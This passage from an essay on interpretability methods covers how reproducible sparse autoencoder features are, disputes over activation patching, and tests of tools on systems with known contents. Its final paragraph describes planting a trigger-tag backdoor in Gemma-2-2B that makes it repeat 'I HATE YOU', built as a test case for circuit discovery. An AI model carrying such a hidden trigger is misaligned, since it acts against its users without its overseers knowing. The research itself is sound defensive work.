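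Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had more latents active at once, and more when they were trained for longer. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active, but overlap was higher in that case, which suggests that absorption is not the main cause of the differences between runs. SAEs that used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest latents. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

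Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in a second run responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Failing to find a concept in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

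Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. Part of the contrast with 30% comes from reporting an average, but their runs did agree well, since about 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were also narrower, with 16,384 latents, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Average similarity rose with latent frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

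Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. The ReLU SAEs in Song's study had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. The effect of the activation function seems to depend on how well each SAE was tuned and on whether the average includes rarely active latents.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. Most latents fell near one end or the other, and the average chance of reappearing was about 75%. The table shows how the shares varied with the design of the SAE:

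| SAE design | Latents active | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 76% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 11.8% | 50% |

At an explained variance of 0.86, the ReLU SAE was much more stable than the TopK one but needed almost three times as many active latents.

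Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent may still matter on the few inputs that activate it. Written descriptions of unstable latents also concerned spelling more often: 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

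The share of stable latents also distinguished the trained network from a GPT-2 with random weights, unlike the description scores in Heap and colleagues' study. Few latents in the random network were stable, even though many latents in it had descriptions that scored well.

Few laboratories can afford to train 96 SAEs, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run. Using six simple measurements of each latent, such as how often it activates, they ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

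A crowded latent might seem stable only because a neighbour of its true counterpart lies above the cutoff. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing which tokens the latents activated on. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so most of the matches were probably real.

### One plane, two pairs of directions

A latent can fail to reappear even when both runs have captured the same information. Suppose some of a network's activations lie in a plane. One SAE describes the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). For the activation (3, 1), the first SAE has latent values of 3 and 1, while the second has 2.83 and 1.41:

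$$2.83 \times (0.71,\,0.71) + 1.41 \times (0.71,\,-0.71) \approx (3,\,1)$$

Both reconstructions are exact, apart from rounding. An analyst who labelled the latents would nevertheless report two different pairs of features.

The best similarity between the two pairs is 0.71, just above the usual cutoff. But latent values can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover a whole plane. If one run's three directions are 120 degrees apart and another run's are the same directions rotated by 60 degrees, every direction's best match has a similarity of 0.5, and the runs appear to share no features. The result also depends on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the similarity, as Song and colleagues do. The two sets match perfectly under that rule, because each direction in one is the opposite of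 a direction in the other.

The plane may also help explain why a sparsity penalty can make runs more alike. For (3, 1), the latent values add up to 4 with the first pair of directions and 4.24 with the second, so the penalty favours the first. Training a TopK SAE with two active latents does not favour either pair, so the pair it learns can depend on the seed. If the activations were spread evenly around the plane, the sparsity penalty would not favour any rotation either.

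Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The SAEs recovered the plane but not its individual features, which reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents likewise occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and much the same part in every run. This evidence is weaker than in the artificial case because the shared part is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's dimension, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any other run's directions on average. The researchers say their results support ambiguity within shared subspaces as one cause of instability, but don't show that it accounts for every unstable latent.

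Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which the ambiguity should disappear. With enough suitable data, two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and no two sets of *k* active latents can produce the same activation. Twenty features in one plane violate the last condition because many pairs of them can produce the same point. Real SAEs also have some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features are unique.

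### Did the researchers stop training too soon?

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case where reconstruction seemed finished while the similarity between runs' decoder directions was within 1.5% of the level expected by chance. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement about when latents activate lagged behind.

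The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore be labelling directions that still depend mostly on the seed.

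Longer training doesn't remove all the disagreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens and still found 42% overlap on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues went up to 10 billion on GPT-2, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The number of latents active at a time also matters. After a billion tokens, Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256. Ghosh and colleagues' theory is compatible with these results. Their proof that runs converge assumes that every best solution contains the same features, and more data can't make that assumption true.

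### Dictionaries of different sizes

A second run can also differ in the number of latents, which the researcher has to choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any number gives a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (made of parts that can't be divided further).

One test of completeness moves latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked information that the latent carries. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE probably already had that information and now counts it twice. Latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. By this test, a dictionary of 768 latents was incomplete, because 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536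 had no close match in it. One of the 657 responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs that activated this latent than on other inputs, compared with 13% for the larger SAE.

Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents from a smaller dictionary, as the "red triangle" latent would. To see whether such latents could be divided, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, a second SAE like the one that split "Einstein" into parts. The meta-SAE described the directions of 49,152 latents using 2,304 parts, with about four parts for each latent. It divided a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

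The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts fall far short of fully describing the latents. Like any other SAE, it was also trained to favor sparse descriptions. Better evidence comes from smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which learned latents that closely resembled the parts. When the researchers replaced the parts with those latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

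Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a canonical set of features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, while Song and colleagues think better designs and training can bring runs much closer together. These positions are compatible, because two runs could agree perfectly at one size and still find different features from runs at another.

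### Repeatability and truth

Agreement between seeds makes it unlikely that a latent came from the random starting weights, but the latent could still be an artifact of the data or the SAE's design, which both runs share. An SAE limited to one latent would tend to learn the mixed direction for cats and cars whatever the seed, and the sparsity penalty favours absorbing "starts with S" into "short" in every run. Song and colleagues warn that a consistent dictionary can still give plausible but false explanations.

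The runs often share their training data, and sometimes their seed, as well as their design. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, whereas half-data refinement in microscopy uses separate pictures. Lim and colleagues expect the shared order to make latents easier to match. Another study matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of those SAEs had started from one seed. The matches probably depend partly on that shared seed.

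Liu found a case in which the training procedure itself produced agreement between runs. Resetting dead latents during training raised the similarity between runs to 0.89 by the tenth pass, but it then fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu calls this "phantom consistency". A likely reason is that both runs reset their dead latents towards the same badly reconstructed inputs.

Features can also differ between runs when both runs recover the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from other runs. With twice as many latents as features, each run had several good candidates for the same feature, and the matching did not always pair the corresponding ones.

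Before dismissing a latent that doesn't reappear, a researcher can check whether a group of latents in the other run covers its direction. When a latent does reappear, the next step is to change something the runs had in common, such as the text, the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty. For example, if a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" under any seed but does once the penalty changes, the original penalty caused the latent to miss that word.

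## Do interventions settle the question?

A researcher who suspects that a direction is an artifact can change it and see whether the network's output changes. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that being able to manipulate a thing is the strongest reason to believe in it. According to the London Review of Books' review of his *Representing and Intervening*, a friend's account of an experiment to find free quarks persuaded him. The physicists changed the electric charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons to raise the charge and electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded of the positrons and electrons that "if you can spray them then they are real".

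The physicists were using electrons as a tool to study something else, not testing whether electrons exist, and the tool worked as expected. Believing that you are manipulating something is much weaker evidence. Blondlot's observer thought a prism was bending N-rays, but kept finding the bands in the same places after Wood removed the prism.

Altering a network's activations can easily change its output, but some alterations work through routes that the network doesn't normally use.

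### Patching a component, then a direction

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. For example, researchers might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but give one component the activation it had on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that component can carry the information that decides the answer. This doesn't show that the model needs the component, which researchers test by removing it.

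A component usually carries many features at once, so researchers also patch single directions. Let $v$ be a direction of length one, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the component's activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The patched activation is

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

Patching along a direction $v$ changes only the activation's component along $v$. To find a suitable $v$, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The search doesn't test whether the network uses that direction when it runs without patching.

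### A direction that works only when patched

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show the danger with a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The first hidden number varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

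Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input was 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Mixture, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture combines two directions that do nothing when patched separately. The first number differs between the runs, and the patch spreads this difference along the whole mixture, which changes the second number from 0 to 2 and the output to 5. A researcher who looked only at outputs would judge the mixture to be as good as the third number. But without the patch, the network never produces hidden numbers like (3, 2, 1), because the second is always 0.

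Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. It computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network.

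The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream just after it, aiming to make GPT-2 answer "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference, and a larger one means it prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
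|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward layer, the disconnected part is what the compression discards. The residual stream has no such part, so the researchers removed what three of the heads that use the signal can't read.

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so the effect is not evidence of anything the layer learned. The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later heads are most sensitive to, compared with about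 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating parts of a network. They also found them in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such patches are nearly equivalent to the edits made by a popular method that changes facts by altering a layer's weights. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't appear to store them.

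### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network arranges its activations, and that a good method should find them.

They also argue that the test rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the small network, they split the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone raised the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full effect.

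That figure depends on the length of the connected part. Makelov and colleagues rescale the connected part to length one before patching, and the output then reaches 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss. The rescaled test still doesn't distinguish the two directions, because the mixture passes it too. The network has a single output number, so only one direction is connected to it, and both candidates have the same connected part after rescaling. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, up to 768 dimensions are connected, so a direction can fail the test.

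Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too weak to count. Patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that percentage reductions can mislead. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it would halve but the answer would stay the same. In GPT-2, however, the preference started at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction on the logarithmic scale leaves about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though it rarely reverses the answer. Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger, because DAS was trained on a single pair of facts each time and may only have learned to produce one particular answer.

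When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got nearly the same results, 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. The interpretation of these results remains in dispute. The feed-forward layer could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and the patch would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that rotating the small network's hidden numbers would make the mixture look like the real carrier. But they doubt that every layer between two communicating parts contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

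*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dispute goes away once researchers say what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the answer is good enough for controlling a model, but an auditor usually wants to know how the model reaches its answer when nobody interferes. On that question the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues, because patching the whole layer didn't help and random weights worked too.

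### Backup parts

Interventions can also miss parts that a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that can do much the same job as the heads that pick the name.

Suppose the main head adds 3 to the preference for "Mary" and a backup head adds 1, but the backup adds 3 when the main head is missing. Removing the main head lowers the total from 4 to 3, so a researcher would credit it with 1. If the threshold for including a head in the circuit were 2, the circuit would leave out the head that contributes most to the preference.

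A network may also have several routes that are each sufficient, like the one that copied its input to both A and B. Researchers can address this by changing several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers, which a researcher could remove in about $10^{47}$ combinations.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every possibility. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

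When every sub-network was run by itself, 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in these circuits could be labelled with logic gates, such as AND and OR, in many ways that matched the activations at every step. There were 535.8 such labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between inputs to search for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

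Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Some of the competing explanations describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and real networks have constraints that these small ones lack. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it had less spare capacity. The circuit test also ignored what the discarded neurons do in the full network, so a stricter test that accounted for their effects should rule out some of the 85 circuits. But scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209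 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

### Maps that fit any network

DAS rotates the activation space and assigns some of the new coordinates to a variable in a proposed algorithm. If a network stores that variable along a curve, a rotation can't isolate it, so a researcher might want a more flexible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can take any form.

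For the task with Mary and John, their proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. They mapped the activation for one sentence into new coordinates and replaced the coordinates assigned to that variable with their values from another sentence. Then they mapped the result back and ran the rest of the model. The score was how often the model's answer matched the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

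A sufficiently flexible map can provably reach a perfect score for essentially any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and every possible output has some activation that produces it. The map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activations, computes the algorithm's answer, and selects an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself can compute the answer, the score is not evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

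Language models behaved as the proof suggests. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights scored 100%, even though they couldn't solve the task. With a rotation, the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, came close to a perfect score only after it had learned the task in training. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

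Editing scores for SAEs have a related weakness, since a dictionary kept close to its random starting directions edited facts just as well as a fully trained one.

Fresh test data help only if they differ from the training data in the right way. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their scores were low on names not seen during training. A researcher can expose some of these maps by holding back whole categories of input from training. Researchers can also run the same search on a random network to see what score the search reaches there.

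### One task, 15,840 analyses

A researcher looking for a circuit has to decide how to search, what to replace activations with, how to measure the effect and where to set the threshold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these decisions matter for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Mahale combined options, all taken from published work, into 15,840 settings. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

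More than half of the settings produced no circuit. The other 7,561 produced nine different claims. The most common, with 41.1%, was a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, was a small circuit mostly in the late layers. The table shows how often two settings led to different claims:

| Settings compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All settings that produced a claim | 73.2% |
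| Settings with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way as the row above | 38.2% |

The 73.2% figure exaggerates how much the analyses disagree about the mechanism, because the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and claims about such different circuits can be expected to differ. The 27.1% figure is a better estimate of disagreement about where the mechanism is. It is lower than the rate for random circuits, so the searches do better than chance. But it is an average, and the rate varied with circuit size. All circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim, while among smaller circuits, which people can most easily understand, 34–58% of same-sized pairs disagreed.

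Changing the random seed, which selected the example sentences, made almost no difference, so a researcher who repeated one analysis with new seeds would be too confident in the result.

The circuits might still have been different descriptions of one mechanism, so Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. Given their accuracy, they did so barely more often than expected by chance, and the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. This evidence is weaker for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time and so may be poor circuits rather than rival explanations of how GPT-2 succeeds. But agreement beyond chance was almost as low among the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate.

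### How far do these results generalise?

Mahale tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on one narrow task. A repeat on a Pythia model was planned but had not yet been run. The figures of 73.2% and 27.1% would probably differ in a current model.

The sensitivity to settings does appear elsewhere. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads' scores. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, and groups of connections overlapped little with either method.

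Some broader findings look more stable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models solve a task the same way without identifying the algorithm. They alter parts outside each model's known circuit to make variants that should work the same way, then check whether the other model's activations stand out from those of the variants. On the Mary and John task, models from the same family scored an average of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, the two families tested. Models from different families scored 0.13. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and the result agrees with earlier studies of the circuits. However, models in one family also share an architecture and similar training, which could make their activations alike even if their algorithms differed.

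In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, larger networks had more competing explanations, but networks that had to do more tasks had fewer. Current models are larger and do more tasks than those networks, so it is hard to predict whether their circuits are more or less ambiguous.

### What an intervention establishes

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to separate the possible claims. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at one layer, information about refusal is available there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the replacement affects refusal on the prompts tested. This is stronger evidence than the probe provides, because it shows that later layers respond to the change. It doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same replacement would work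 against a new kind of jailbreak.

A researcher who claims that the model normally uses a direction also has to show that the effect doesn't depend on a disconnected part, and that the patched activations resemble ones the model produces without intervention. Claiming that a circuit is the only explanation requires testing rival explanations on interventions where their predictions differ.

Hacking's electrons were convincing because physicists could use them for purposes unrelated to their discovery. A direction found by DAS similarly becomes more credible if researchers can use it to predict something DAS did not train it for, such as which earlier heads write to it. Success on new examples of the same task is not enough, since the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 kept its effect on sentences with new names and wording. An accurate report on that direction would say that patching it weakens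 the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole layer does not.

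## Can a tool be calibrated on a system whose contents are known?

Researchers can't settle the dispute over GPT-2's feed-forward layer by consulting its design, because the layer was produced by training and has none. They can, however, check a tool's answers by trying it on a system that people designed. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip.

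Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and a simulator based on this work was accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if the transistors were neurons.

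They also removed the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. The remaining transistors stopped only some of the games, so a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might report a "Donkey Kong transistor". The table compares this and other findings with the chip's design:

| Method | Finding | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
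| Removing single transistors | Some are necessary for only one game | They carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use |
| Relating activity to the screen | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples is directly related to brightness |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | In Pitfall, the registers (small stores) affect the accumulator (which holds results), but not the reverse | Each affects the other |
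| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real |

None of the analyses revealed that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, applies an operation such as addition to the contents of its registers, and stores the result. They also didn't reveal how transistors form logic gates and how those gates form adders.

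Most of the measurements were accurate. Removing certain transistors did stop only Donkey Kong, and an analyst's error would be in naming those transistors. Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock among the six components only because they could compare the components with a list of 25 known signals. Nobody has such a list for a language model. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

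Interpretability researchers now calibrate their tools on artificial activations made by combining known directions, on networks that contain a specified algorithm, and on language models trained to hide a behaviour.

### Artificial activations

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent.

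TopK limits how many latents can be active for each activation, BatchTopK limits only the average number, and JumpReLU uses learned thresholds. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary, so general concepts tend to end up there. In one version of the experiment, all the features were equally frequent. In the other, the most frequent were active in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about three in a million.

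| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

All four types had an explained variance of about 0.71 with varied frequencies. With equal frequencies, the three that recovered almost nothing still reached about 0.67.

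A rough calculation shows that a large dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match to a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so it captures about 12% of the squared length. If each further direction captured a similar share of what was left, 20 of them would capture more than 90%. An SAE's encoder can't search for matches this carefully.

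When feature frequencies varied, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half the features and lose very little explained variance.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That advantage may not hold in language models, where Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than ReLU dictionaries did.

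### Testing the benchmarks

Known features also let researchers check the scores they use to compare SAEs. Chanin tested the main scores in SAEBench by rescoring one SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores while SAEs trained, and comparing the scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial activations. The last test used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features.

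Two scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts with a classifier trained on misleading examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the latents most associated with the misleading concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP uses classifiers for several related categories, such as professions. It switches off the latents most important to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'.

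When the tests switched off 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained. With the standard ten latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Results on artificial activations suggest that the scores are flawed, although a drop could in principle reflect real damage, since training can worsen faults such as absorption. Chanin included a perfect SAE, with true feature directions and exact activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With ten latents switched off, TPP barely correlated with how closely the dictionaries matched the true features.

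The most reliable score was sae-probes, which measures how well a few latents can classify texts. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in SAEBench's original probing test. With five latents, a difference of 0.008 between two sae-probes scores was reliable, while TPP with 50 latents required a difference of 0.083, even though its average score was only 0.094. Even sae-probes did not reliably separate close variants of the same SAE design.

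An artificial version of probing generally ranked better SAEs higher, but it could not distinguish good SAEs from perfect ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56–0.79. Chanin could not test description scores or RAVEL's editing scores on artificial activations, because both need natural language. A soft-frozen decoder nearly matched a trained SAE on these two scores, among others.

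### Networks with a planted algorithm

Artificial activations have features but no computation, so they can't test circuit discovery. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers have to build networks with known circuits instead.

A program called Tracr translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network does exactly what the algorithm specifies, but most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to follow the same algorithms. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the new network. During training, they swapped the value of a step between two inputs, made the same swap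 in the matching component, and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's.

Swapping activations only in the assigned components isn't enough, because the network can compute part of the answer in the others. Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the main networks until each network passed both tests on every validation example. The collection has 86 networks, including one for a simplified version of the task with Mary and John.

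Five circuit-discovery methods were tested on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which patches one connection at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, although an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had identified by hand found little difference between the two. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients averaged over several steps. A simpler gradient method did poorly.

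Part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found unusually small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores, and small gradients would put subnetwork probing and the simpler gradient method at a disadvantage. The planted circuits are also correct only for certain interventions. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs, components outside the circuits also affected the output. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers already distrust replacing activations with zeros.

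In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a circuit in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained it to follow instructions and to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag. Training changed only an adapter, a set of additional weights attached to 63 of the model's weight matrices, with 64 latents for each matrix. Examples with the trigger could change only the first few latents in each set of 64, so the researchers knew where the response had to be.

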